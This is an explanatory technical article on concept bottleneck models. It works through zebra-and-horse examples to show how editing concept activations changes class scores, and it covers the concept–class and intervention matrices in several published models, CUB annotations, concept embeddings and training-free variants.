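# Intervention matrices in concept bottleneck models: changing class outputs by editing concepts, without retraining

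## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what does it mean to intervene in one?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning classifier that works in two steps. It first scores an input, usually an image, for a list of concepts, which are properties that people have names for, such as "striped" or "has hooves". Each score is called a concept activation. The model then computes the class, such as "zebra" or "horse", using only those scores. In an intervention, a person who notices a wrong activation replaces it and has the model compute the class again.

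An ordinary image classifier is a single network trained end to end, from pixels to class, and the numbers in its inner layers rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the paper that named these models, give the example of a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with a model's help. With an end-to-end network, she can't find out whether the model scored the joint space as too narrow, or what grade it would give if she told it that the x-ray shows a bone spur.

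### The two parts

The concept predictor maps the input to concept activations. The label predictor maps the activations to class scores, one number for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the model's answer. With x for the input, g for the concept predictor and f for the label predictor:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here ĉ is the list of concept activations and ŷ the predicted class. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) defines g as producing a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, for instance the probability that the picture contains a red object, and f as mapping those numbers linearly to a label such as "apple" or "pear". A linear f multiplies the concept activations by a matrix with a row for each concept and a column for each class. Not every label predictor is linear. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer to identify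 birds, but a small three-layer network to grade knee x-rays, and no single matrix can replace that network.

Suppose a photograph shows a zebra standing in shade. The concept predictor returns 0.9 for "has hooves", 0.9 for "has a mane" and only 0.1 for "striped", because the shade reduces the contrast between the stripes. The label predictor receives only these three numbers, not the photograph. Hooves and a mane without stripes describe a horse, so "horse" gets the highest score. The label predictor handled its input correctly, and a person can see that the error is in the "striped" activation.

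Activations take several forms. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes soft models, which pass on a probability for each concept, from hard models, which first round it to 0 or 1. Other models pass on a raw score or, as in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025), the similarity between the image and the concept's name.

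Correcting a concept works cleanly only because the class depends on the concepts alone. Koh and colleagues discuss two designs that lack this property. One predicts the concepts and the class separately from the same inner features, so editing a concept doesn't change the class. The other feeds its last step both the concepts and the image. An edit then has some effect, but the image may still supply the information about the concept that the edit was meant to replace. In an ordinary network, a probe (a small classifier fitted to the network's inner activations) may recover "bone spur" fairly well, but Koh and colleagues point out that it remains unclear how to change those activations to alter only that concept.

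One simple way to build a bottleneck is to resize one layer of an existing network so that it has one neuron per concept, and to add a training penalty whenever a neuron's output differs from the annotated value of its concept. This requires training images with concept annotations, which take money and expert time to produce. After training, the model needs no annotations to make predictions.

### Intervening

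Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the formal definition. A person chooses a set S of concepts, replaces the predicted activations in S with the true values, and keeps the model's predictions for all the rest. The label predictor then runs on the mixed list c̃:

ŷ = f(c̃), where c̃ takes the true values for concepts in S and the predicted values elsewhere

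For the shaded zebra, S contains only "striped". The person raises its activation from 0.1 to 1 and leaves hooves and mane unchanged, and the label predictor computes new class scores. "Zebra" may now score higher than "horse", depending on how much weight the label predictor gives to stripes. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that a standard intervention affects only the concepts the user changes, so if the list also contained "black and white", that activation would stay at the low value caused by the shade.

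In causal research, "intervention" means changing something in the world. Koh and colleagues state explicitly that they mean changing a value inside the model. In their example, swelling accompanies knee arthritis but does not cause it. Inducing swelling in a patient would not affect the arthritis, but correcting the model's value for "swelling" can still make its predicted arthritis grade more accurate, because the two tend to occur together.

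An intervention also differs from retraining, which adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that both parts learned from data, and so changes its behaviour on every later image. An intervention leaves the parameters unchanged and applies to only one image. It takes effect at once and needs no training data, but the model may mistake the next zebra in the shade for a horse again. Some edits fall between the two. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) describes EluciDebug, an email sorter whose users raise or lower the weight of individual words by hand. These edits last because they change the parameters, even though nobody retrains the sorter on new examples.

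A person who intervenes corrects a concept, such as "striped", and the model then computes the class from it, which may still be wrong. If she instead changed the output from "horse" to "zebra", she would need to know the answer already, and the model would be superfluous for that image. Teso and colleagues draw a similar distinction for email. A user who tells the sorter that a colleague's message about baseball is personal corrects one label but cannot choose which words the sorter relies on.

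Intervening is useful only where people can recognise a concept more easily than a class. Koh and colleagues observe that a user may find it easier to name the colour of a bird's wing than its exact species, whereas almost anyone who sees a zebra's stripes also knows the animal. In medicine, a radiologist may realise that what the model scored as a bone spur is an artefact in the image. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) describes a clinician who finds that a predicted concept disagrees with her own analysis and corrects it before the label predictor runs again. Shin and colleagues stress how much effort it takes experts to check every concept, so they study which concepts to correct first. Many experiments replace the person with what Koh and colleagues call an oracle, a program that looks up the true value of a concept in the dataset's annotations.

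### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the model.

- Independent training fits the concept predictor to annotated images and, separately, fits the label predictor to the true concept values.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first and then fits the label predictor to its output.
- Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising the class error plus the concept error multiplied by a weight λ.

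The choice of training scheme affects whether the values supplied in an intervention resemble those the label predictor was trained on. Under independent training, the label predictor is trained on true concept values, which are also what a person supplies when intervening. In ordinary use, however, it receives predicted values that contain errors, and *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) cites this mismatch among the scheme's drawbacks. Sequential training uses predicted values instead, which removes the mismatch in ordinary use but introduces one during interventions. Joint training lets the activations drift from their named meanings wherever that helps separate the classes, and a smaller λ allows more drift. At λ = 0, nothing ties the activations to the concepts, and the model is an ordinary network.

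Before any intervention, Koh and colleagues measured error rates on bird identification of 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, against 17.5% for a standard network. The joint model had the lowest error of the three, but its λ of only 0.01 put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly. On the knee x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

### CUB, the standard test set

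The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, which Shin and colleagues call the standard dataset for studying concept bottleneck models. According to Caltech, it holds 11,788 images of 200 species, each annotated for 312 binary attributes. The technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, explains that the images came from Flickr and that several workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, checked each one. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour.

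Those annotations are noisy because each came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and one worker might call a belly "red" where another would call it "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. They then kept only the attributes that this vote assigned to at least 10 species, which left 112. A linear label predictor for CUB thus has a matrix of 112 rows and 200 columns, or 22,400 entries.

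Because of the vote, every experiment that uses these values as corrections treats what is typical of the species as the "true" value of a concept, which may not match the bird in the picture. Females, juveniles and partly hidden birds can all differ from it. Koh and colleagues call their intervention results optimistic for this reason, and because they assume that experts never misidentify a concept, though they did restrict corrections to parts of the bird visible in the photograph. Caltech also warns that CUB shares images with ImageNet, a much larger collection commonly used for pretraining, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test photographs. Koh and colleagues' bird model started from such a network.

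### History

Researchers were classifying inputs by named attributes before the term "concept bottleneck" existed. Koh and colleagues trace the approach to two 2009 papers, one by Kumar and colleagues on recognising faces and one by Lampert and colleagues on identifying animals. End-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than such systems, and many researchers concluded that using readable concepts meant accepting worse performance. The approach remained in use mainly for problems with very few training examples per class, where concepts shared between classes help most. From about 2018 it returned in specialised systems, including one for diagnosing retinal diseases.

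The 2020 paper showed that a developer could convert a modern network into a concept bottleneck model with little or moderate loss of accuracy. It also systematically studied intervention, which earlier work had not explored. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) calls that paper the seminal work on learning concepts from human annotations.

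### What papers call the matrix

The phrase "intervention matrix" comes from Sun and colleagues, who use it for a table of zeros and ones in their model, SupCBM. The table has a row for each concept and a column for each class, and a 1 means that the concept should count towards the class. For example, "has hooves" would have a 1 under both "horse" and "zebra", while "striped" would have a 1 only under "zebra". Sun and colleagues fill in the table using answers from the language model GPT-4, keep it fixed, and multiply the concept activations by it to get class scores. The phrase is not widely used; Sinha and Zhang call the table an "intervention awareness matrix" when describing the same model.

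In a broader sense, an intervention matrix is any matrix of relations, among concepts or between concepts and classes, that is used to turn edited concepts into new class scores. A matrix that relates concepts to classes is called a concept–class matrix. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) refer to classifier weights in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, while *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) uses the term "concept weight matrix" and puts the classes in the rows.

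A concept–concept matrix records how concepts relate to one another, and its form and name vary. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* models the concepts with a joint normal distribution and represents their relations in a covariance matrix. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* uses a co-occurrence matrix. In fuzzy cognitive maps, an older tool for simulating how factors influence each other, the usual term is adjacency matrix, which *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) defines with entries between −1 and 1. Unlike a covariance matrix, which is symmetric, an adjacency matrix can represent stripes influencing hooves without hooves influencing stripes.

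Sammani and colleagues also describe a Gram matrix, which they compute from the numerical representations of the concept names. It relates the dimensions of those representations to each other. Its rows and columns therefore don't stand for concepts, and a person can't use it to see how "striped" affects "zebra".

### Three meanings of "without retraining"

In its weakest sense, "without retraining" means that no training happens when someone corrects a concept. This is true of every concept bottleneck model that permits intervention, including those of Koh and colleagues, who had trained both parts of their models on annotated data beforehand.

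A stronger claim is that the step from concepts to classes was never trained. This is true of the models by Sun and colleagues and by Sammani and colleagues. Sammani and colleagues write that all earlier concept bottleneck models train this step, but Sun and colleagues had used a fixed matrix the year before. Both groups still train something on the concept side. Sun and colleagues train it with class labels, so information about the classes shapes the activations even though the matrix never changes. The claim is only partly true of Shi and colleagues' model, which accepts a new class name without fitting a new classifier but uses a trained layer to turn the name into weights.

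In the strongest sense of "training-free", no part of the model was trained for the task at hand. The best candidates build on CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases in the same numerical space so that a program can compare them directly. Shi and colleagues cite a method by Menon and Vondrick (2023) as training-free in this sense. CLIP itself was trained on a very large collection of captioned images, so the claim covers only the new task. Many other models take their concept activations straight from CLIP, but Sammani and colleagues note that these still train a classifier from concepts to classes, so they are training-free only in the weakest sense.

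## How do edited concepts become new class scores?

Where the label predictor is linear, one multiplication and one addition turn concept activations into class scores:

s = cW + b

Here c is the row of concept activations, W is the concept–class matrix, b contains one constant per class, and s is the list of class scores. The entry in row j and column k of W is the number of points class k gains per unit of concept j, and it can be negative. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) writes the same product with the matrix transposed and without the constants. Developers usually obtain W by training, but an edit works the same way if someone filled in the matrix by hand.

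Take a model that distinguishes horses, zebras and giraffes by four concepts, with b set to zero. For a photograph of a zebra whose stripes are hard to make out, the concept predictor returns these activations:

| Concept | Activation | Horse | Zebra | Giraffe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooves | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stripes | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Plain coat | 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Long neck | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
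| **Class score** | | **2.1** | **1.5** | **1.1** |

To compute a class's score, the model multiplies each concept's activation by its entry in that class's column, then adds the products. "Horse" gets 0.9 × 1 from hooves and 0.6 × 2 from plain coat, for a total of 2.1. "Zebra" gets 0.9 × 1 from hooves and 0.3 × 2 from stripes, for a total of 1.5, so the model predicts "horse".

### The effect of one edit

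A person now raises stripes from 0.3 to 1. She could recalculate the whole table, but she needs only one row of it. If the activation of concept j changes by d, the new scores are

s′ = s + d × (row j of W)

because every other activation contributes exactly what it did before. Here d is 0.7 and the stripes row is (0, 2, 0), so the edit adds (0, 1.4, 0). The scores become 2.1, 2.9 and 1.1, and the answer changes to "zebra".

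The amount added depends only on d and the row, not on the photograph or the values of the other three concepts. The effects of several edits add up, regardless of the order in which the person makes them.

Koh and colleagues use such combined edits in their bird model. Many CUB attributes are separate concepts that describe the same property, such as "red wing" and "black wing". Koh and colleagues correct the whole group at once because they assume that a person looking at the wing will name its colour rather than answer yes or no for each colour. Attributes whose names begin the same way, such as those for back pattern, form one group. In the zebra example, stripes and plain coat would belong together. Correcting them together changes stripes to 1 and plain coat to 0, which also lowers the "horse" score by 1.2 and leaves scores of 0.9, 2.9 and 1.1.

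### When an edit changes the answer

Call the model's current answer A and the correct class B. The margin m is A's score minus B's score. An edit of size d to concept j gives B an extra d × (B's entry − A's entry) relative to A, with both entries taken from row j. B overtakes A when this gain exceeds the margin. If B has the larger entry, the condition is

d > m / (B's entry − A's entry)

For the zebra, the margin is 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6 and the entries for stripes differ by 2, so the stripes activation must rise by more than 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. The two classes tie at an activation of exactly 0.6, and anything higher gives "zebra". Writing in 0.7 would be enough, so the person doesn't have to be certain of the stripes.

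If A has the larger entry, she must lower the activation instead. "Plain coat" gives 2 points to "horse" and none to "zebra", so its activation has to fall by more than 0.3. With more than two classes, B must also score higher than every other class, so the change in activation must meet a separate condition for each one.

Editing hooves cannot change the predicted class. All three entries in that row are 1, so raising or lowering the activation changes every score by the same amount and leaves the margins between them unchanged. The class probabilities also stay the same if the model computes them with the softmax function, as classifiers commonly do. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so an amount added to every score cancels out. The same is true of any row with equal entries, such as (5, 5, 5). Editing hooves could change the prediction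 if the model had a fourth class with a different entry, such as "dolphin".

Limits on the activations create another obstacle. If they run from 0 to 1, a person can raise concept j by at most 1 minus its current value and lower it by at most its current value. Suppose the constant for "zebra" were −1 instead of 0, as might happen if zebras were rare in the training data. "Zebra" would then start at 0.5, which is 1.6 below "horse". Stripes would have to rise by more than 0.8 to close the gap but can rise by only 0.7, which would leave "zebra" at 1.9 and "horse" at 2.1. Setting plain coat to 0 would reduce "horse" to 0.9, but then "giraffe" would score highest, at 1.1. The other two concepts do not separate horses from zebras. No single edit can therefore correct this error, but correcting both stripes and plain coat gives "zebra" the highest score, 1.9.

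Hard models only allow edits that change a concept from 0 to 1 or back. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that rounds activations at 0.5. With the original constants, the zebra's activations would become 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the scores 3, 1 and 1. Setting stripes to 1 would then produce a tie between "horse" and "zebra", because plain coat is still 1. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) describes hard models that draw several random lists of zeros and ones from the predicted probabilities and average the resulting class predictions. If stripes had a probability of 0.3, they would be present in about three lists out of ten, and setting stripes to 1 would make them present in all ten.

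Someone who wants the right class to win by a clear lead can add that lead to the margin. For "zebra" to lead by 0.5, stripes must rise by at least (0.6 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.55. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) applies the same reasoning, including the extra lead, to edits of the matrix itself.

### Which value to write in

Hoffmann and colleagues separate two decisions in any intervention: which concepts to edit, and what values to give them. If the activations are probabilities, the second decision is easy, because 1 means present and 0 means absent. Many label predictors take raw scores instead. The sigmoid function converts a raw score ℓ into a probability:

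σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 to about 0.88. Setting the zebra's raw score for stripes to 1 would therefore express only 73% confidence that it has stripes, and setting it to 0 would mean "undecided" rather than "absent". As Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, only an infinite raw score corresponds to a probability of exactly 1 or 0, and multiplying infinity by a matrix gives no useful result.

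Koh and colleagues mark a concept as present by setting its value to the 95th percentile of its raw scores over the training images, and as absent by setting it to the 5th percentile. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) explains that this keeps the edited activation within the range of values on which the label predictor was trained.

The rule can lower a class's score even when a person confirms a concept that supports it. Suppose the 95th percentile for stripes is 2. Confirming a zebra's stripes raises their raw score by 3 if the model gave them −1, but if the model gave them 3, it lowers that score by 1 and so reduces the class score for "zebra". The rule can also fail for rare concepts. If fewer than 5% of the training images contain stripes, the 95th percentile will belong to an animal without them, even if the concept predictor ranks every image correctly. Koh and colleagues' cut-off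 of 10 bird species out of 200 allows concepts close to that limit.

Koh and colleagues call the rule ad hoc. Interventions worked better on their independently trained bird model, whose label predictor takes zeros and ones, than on the sequential and joint models, and they suspected that the percentiles were part of the reason. To test this, they trained another joint model whose label predictor took probabilities. It responded better to interventions, but its error rate without them was 22.4%, 2.5 points higher than that of the joint model that used raw scores. They suspect that squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 makes training harder.

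The paper describes its treatment of hidden bird parts in two ways. In the main text, the predicted value stays in place. In the appendix, it is set to 0, marking the concept as absent regardless of what is typical of the species. The two procedures can give different class scores, because a concept left alone still contributes its predicted amount, while setting it to 0 replaces that amount.

Hoffmann and colleagues use a fixed probability instead of a percentile. They choose a small number ε and set a concept's raw score to the value that corresponds to a probability of 1 − ε if the concept is present, or ε if it is absent. The choice of ε greatly affects the raw score. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a raw score of 2.94, and 0.999 to 6.91. In their model, the inserted score also determines how far related concepts move.

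Almudévar and colleagues choose the values to insert before training. They train the model to keep the raw score of a yes-or-no concept near 3 when the concept is present and near −3 when it is absent, and an intervention then replaces the score with one of those two numbers. This avoids having to guess a value, but it can't help someone who already has a trained model. Almudévar and colleagues also doubt that any inserted value can be right for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, since a raw score may carry other information about the image, and replacing the score for "striped" with a single number would erase that information too.

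Shi and colleagues add to the activations rather than replace them. Their model, MM-CBM, compares an image with class names through a shared list of concepts. For each concept labelled as present in the image, they increase the activation by 0.5, 1 or 2 times δ, the 90th percentile of the model's positive activations for images. δ is 6.60 on ImageNet and 2.24 on CUB. Adding preserves most of the differences between strong and weak activations, whereas replacing the whole list with zeros and ones erases them. Unlike the percentile rule, adding cannot lower the activation of a present concept, but it leaves false activations of absent concepts in place. After the addition, they rescale the activations and rerun the scoring procedure from the start.

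### Normalised scores and shortlists of concepts

MM-CBM needs this full recalculation because its class scores are not a plain matrix product. The model first sets negative activations to zero, both for the image and for each class name. Let u be the resulting list for the image and v the list for one class. The score of that class is

score = t × (sum of the n largest products of matching entries in u and v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

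where t is a positive constant that training sets, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In their main classification experiments n is 5, so on ImageNet each class score depends on five of 4,751 concepts. Setting negative values to zero already causes one departure from the row rule, since an edit that raises an activation from −3 to −1 has no effect.

Dividing by the length of u means that an edit to one concept changes every class score. In the zebra example, the length of the activation list is 1.13 before the edit and 1.48 after it. Dividing the original scores by this length gives:

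| | Horse | Zebra | Giraffe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes at 0.3 | 1.86 | 1.33 | 0.98 |
| Stripes at 1 | 1.42 | 1.96 | 0.75 |

"Horse" loses 0.44 points although its entry for stripes is 0. The division doesn't change the order of the classes, because all three scores have the same divisor. Dividing by the length of v multiplies each column of the matrix by a fixed factor, so someone who keeps all the concepts and applies this factor to the entries can still use the flip condition to predict the winner. A concept with equal entries for all classes may have unequal ones after this scaling, and editing it can then change the answer.

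Keeping only the largest products also breaks the flip condition. Suppose the zebra model counted just one concept per class and did not normalise. "Horse" would get 1.2 from plain coat, while "zebra" and "giraffe" would each get 0.9 from hooves, since stripes contribute only 0.6 to "zebra". The stripes activation would then have to rise by more than 0.3 for "zebra" to overtake "horse", because the first 0.15 only brings the contribution from stripes level with that from hooves. The flip condition, applied to the margin of 0.3 between the two classes, wrongly gives a little over 0.3 / 2 = 0.15. Setting stripes to 1 adds 1.1 points to "zebra" instead of 1.4, because the 0.9 from hooves drops out of the sum. Editing hooves no longer cancels out either, because raising it to 1 adds 0.1 to "zebra" and "giraffe" but nothing to "horse".

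Explanations that involve thousands of concepts are hard to follow, so Panousis and Marcos's models compute a mask for each image, a list of zeros and ones that switches most concepts off. The row rule still holds exactly for the concepts that remain on. A concept that is off effectively has a row of zeros, so editing its activation changes no scores. The model computes the mask from the image, not from the concept activations. If "striped" is off, correcting its activation therefore does not switch it back on, and a person would have to change the mask too.

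### Label predictors that are not linear

A non-linear label predictor has no fixed row for each concept, because the effect of an edit depends on the other activations. Suppose that "zebra" gets its points from the expression

2 × max(0, hooves + stripes − 1)

which is zero unless the two activations together exceed 1. Neural networks contain many steps of this form. With hooves at 0.9, raising stripes from 0.3 to 1 adds 1.4 points, as it did in the linear model. With hooves at 0.1, as for a striped fish, the same edit adds only 0.2.

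The same edit can even have opposite effects in different images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues test their models on an artificial task called XOR, in which the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present and 0 otherwise. Switching on the first concept should change the answer from 0 to 1 if the second is absent, and from 1 to 0 if it is present. A matrix cannot reproduce this, since each row always moves the scores in the same direction. In a linear model, the other concepts affect the margin, and so can influence whether an edit changes the answer, but not how many points the edit adds.

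Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray model has a non-linear label predictor. It computes the arthritis grade, a single number, from ten clinical findings, such as the width of the joint space, through two intermediate layers of 50 numbers each. A radiologist therefore can't read off in advance how much a correction will change the grade. She could if the label predictor were linear, because the matrix would have one column and the grade would change by d times the entry for the corrected finding.

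When Koh and colleagues replaced the network with a simpler linear layer, the model graded about as accurately before any intervention, but corrections helped it less. In the independent and sequential models, the concept predictor was the same with either label predictor, so it can't explain the difference. Koh and colleagues write that they do not know the reason. The result comes from one dataset, but it suggests that a label predictor that makes the effects of edits easy to calculate doesn't necessarily make the best use of those edits.

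### Concept embeddings

The models in *Concept Embedding Models*, known as CEMs, keep a linear label predictor but represent each concept by a vector, a short list of numbers, instead of a single activation. For every image, a CEM computes two vectors per concept: v⁺, which stands for the concept being present, and v⁻, which stands for its being absent. It also predicts the probability p that the concept is present, and mixes the vectors accordingly:

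v = p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts, placed end to end. Its matrix therefore has several rows for each concept, one for every number in that concept's vector.

An intervention sets p to 1 or 0, so there is no problem of choosing a value. In an example from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, a concept is present but the model predicted a probability of 0.1. Correcting it changes the label predictor's input for that concept from 0.1v⁺ + 0.9v⁻ to v⁺.

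The change in the class scores follows from the same algebra as before. Raising p to 1 changes the mixed vector by (1 − p) × (v⁺ − v⁻), and multiplying this by the concept's rows in the matrix gives the points added to each class:

change in scores = (1 − p) × (v⁺ − v⁻) × (the concept's rows of W)

Multiplying the last two factors gives a row with one number per class, which has the same role as the stripes row in the zebra example. But this row depends on the image, because v⁺ and v⁻ do. It might be (0, 2, 0) for one photograph and (0, 0.6, 0) for another. Suppose both start with stripes at 0.3 and a margin of 0.6. Correcting stripes to 1 adds 1.4 points to "zebra" in the first photograph, which is enough to flip the prediction, but only 0.42 in the second, which is too little. The flip condition still applies to each image, but the effect of correcting "striped" can't be predicted from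 W alone.

If a CEM used only its own predictions during training, it would rarely process an unmixed vector before someone intervened. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore add RandInt, which replaces p with the true value for randomly chosen concepts during training. For those concepts, the class error then adjusts only v⁺ if the concept is present and only v⁻ if it is absent.

*Learning to Receive Help* treats single activations as a special case of this scheme, in which v⁺ and v⁻ are each one number. For a model with raw scores, v⁺ and v⁻ are the concept's 95th and 5th percentiles, which are the same for every image. For a model with probabilities, they are 1 and 0, so the image's row is identical to the concept's row in W.

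## Where can the matrix come from if it is not trained?

Developers usually fit the concept–class matrix W to images that people have labelled with the correct class. Besides minimising the class error, many add a penalty for large entries:

minimise: class error + constant × (sum of the absolute values of the entries of W)

An entry is nonzero only if it reduces the class error by more than the penalty it adds, so most entries end up at exactly zero. In the resulting sparse linear layer, each class depends on only a few concepts, which a person can read through.

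A fitted matrix records whatever separated the classes in the training images. If every zebra in them stood on dry grass, "dry grass" may add points to "zebra". Shi and colleagues point to a deeper problem: with a long enough list of concepts, a fitted matrix can be accurate even if the concept activations are random mixtures of the image's features. Let φ be the features, V the weights of an ordinary classifier that works on them directly, and R a random matrix that turns them into "concept activations" φR. If there are at least as many concepts as features, R almost certainly preserves all the information in φ, so some matrix W satisfies

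φRW = φV

for every image. High accuracy alone is therefore no evidence that the activation for "striped" has anything to do with stripes. A fitted matrix also covers only the classes in the training data, and adding one means collecting labelled images and fitting again.

If the matrix is not trained, knowledge of which concepts go with which classes must come from another source. People can write it down, or a program can derive it from the names of the concepts and classes.

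### Tables written by experts

Early work on zero-shot learning, the task of recognising classes without training images of them, relied on human-defined attributes, as Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues recount in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. They cite the 2009 paper on animals by Lampert and colleagues as one example. In this approach, a person records which attributes each class has, and the attribute predictor learns from photographs of other classes. To add the okapi, a zoologist would add one column to the matrix, with a 1 for hooves and for striped legs and a 0 for a long neck. The model could then recognise an okapi, provided it had learned hooves and stripes from other animals.

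SupCBM's table of zeros and ones has the same form as the zoologist's, but GPT-4 fills it in. Koh and colleagues also produce such a table for CUB, by majority vote. Filling in its 22,400 entries by hand would be a lot of work for an expert.

A matrix of zeros and ones is easy to check, but it can favour classes with many attributes. Suppose "horse" has a 1 for hooves and mane, and "zebra" has a 1 for hooves, mane and stripes. For a photograph of a horse with activations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, "horse" scores 1.8 and "zebra" scores 1.9. "Zebra" wins whenever the stripes activation is above zero. Subtracting a constant of 0.5 from the "zebra" score would fix this, as would adding "plain coat" to the list of concepts, but someone has to notice the problem and choose the fix, whereas training would have set the constant automatically.

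### Fuzzy cognitive maps

In a fuzzy cognitive map, the diagnosis is one more concept in the matrix, alongside the signs that point to it. Zakaria (2026), in *A human-centric fuzzy decision support system for medical diagnosis using fuzzy cognitive maps*, illustrates this with three concepts. Each entry gives the influence of the row's concept on the column's:

| | High blood pressure | Chest pain | Heart disease |
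|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Chest pain | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Heart disease | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column acts as a concept–class matrix with a single class, and the 0.30 relates one sign to another. To update the map, the program multiplies the activations by the matrix and applies the sigmoid function to each total. Zakaria's patient starts at 0.80 for high blood pressure, 0.60 for chest pain and 0 for heart disease. The total for heart disease is 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.68. The sigmoid turns this into 0.66, which is above the threshold of 0.60, so the diagnosis is positive.

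A physician then decides that the link from chest pain to heart disease is too weak and recommends 0.80 instead of 0.60. The system moves the entry only part of the way, giving the physician's value a weight of 0.3:

0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.66

Zakaria reports that the edit raises the activation of heart disease from 0.66 to 0.69, but the published numbers don't produce this result. The second calculation starts from the output of the first, in which high blood pressure has dropped to 0.50 and chest pain to 0.56. The new total is 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.56 × 0.66 = 0.57, and the activation is 0.64, lower than before the edit. In a fair comparison, where both calculations use the patient's original values, the edit raises the activation from 0.664 to 0.672, and the diagnosis is positive either way.

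High blood pressure drops to 0.50 because nothing in the map influences it, so its total is 0, and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. Repeated updates therefore overwrite the patient's measurements. After three updates with the original matrix, heart disease reaches 0.63, which is above the threshold, for every possible patient, including one with no symptoms. Holding the measured concepts at their observed values during the updates would prevent this, but the illustration does not include that step.

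Experts supply only the starting matrix. In the full system, training on labelled patient records first adjusts the entries, and the program then blends in the physician's recommendations. The illustration assumes that training changes little. Training cannot add a link that the experts have ruled out.

### Similarity between names

A program can also fill in the matrix from language alone. A text encoder turns a word or phrase into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar vectors to phrases with related meanings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which scales both vectors to length 1, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

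Sammani and colleagues use these similarities for the whole concept–class matrix. Their model, U-F²-CBM, builds on an existing image classifier and computes class scores in four steps:

1. The classifier's network turns the photograph into features, and a small added network maps these to f̃, a list of numbers in the same space as the text embeddings.
2. The text encoder embeds every concept name. With these embeddings as the rows of a matrix C, the concept activations are f̃Cᵀ, the similarity between the image and each concept name. (The ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places.)
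3. The text encoder also embeds a phrase for each class, such as "an image of a zebra", and these become the rows of U. The concept–class matrix is CUᵀ, and each entry is the similarity between a concept's name and a class's phrase.
4. Multiplying the activations by this matrix gives the class scores.

In one line:

s = (f̃Cᵀ)(CUᵀ) = f̃(CᵀC)Uᵀ

The second form groups the same multiplications differently, with the Gram matrix CᵀC in the middle. With the text encoder that Sammani and colleagues use, this matrix has 384 rows and columns, however many concepts there are. If it were the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged, the scores would be f̃Uᵀ, a direct comparison between the image and the class names. Otherwise, the choice of concepts changes the comparison by giving more weight to directions in the text space that many concepts share and removing any direction that no concept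 covers.

In a text space with two dimensions, an image and "zebra" could both be at (0.8, 0.6) and "horse" at (0.6, 0.8). Compared directly with the image, "zebra" scores 1 and "horse" scores 0.96. If the concepts are "striped" at (1, 0) and "maned" at (0, 1), the Gram matrix is the identity and the scores stay the same. Adding "shaggy", a near-synonym of "maned" that is also at (0, 1), doubles the weight of the second dimension. "Zebra" then scores 1.36 and "horse" 1.44, so the prediction changes to "horse".

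To correct "striped", a person needs the first form of the equation, where the concept activations appear as separate numbers.

The network that produces f̃ still needs training. Sammani and colleagues train it so that the direct comparison f̃Uᵀ reproduces the original classifier's probabilities for the same image. This training requires images but no labels, and can run on one consumer graphics card. However, the original classifier learned from labelled images, and the new model relies on that training indirectly. For ResNet-50, a standard network, accuracy on ImageNet is 76.1% with the original classifier, 75.8% with the direct comparison and 73.9% with the concepts in between.

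Sammani and colleagues write that U-F²-CBM outperforms all the trained concept bottleneck models they compare it with. This is true of their best version, which reaches 86.4% on ImageNet, but that version uses a stronger image network than any of its competitors. With networks of similar design, the results are close:

| Image network | U-F²-CBM | Best trained model | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
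| ResNet-50 | 73.9% | 72.9% | 67.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.3% | 79.5% | 75.4% |

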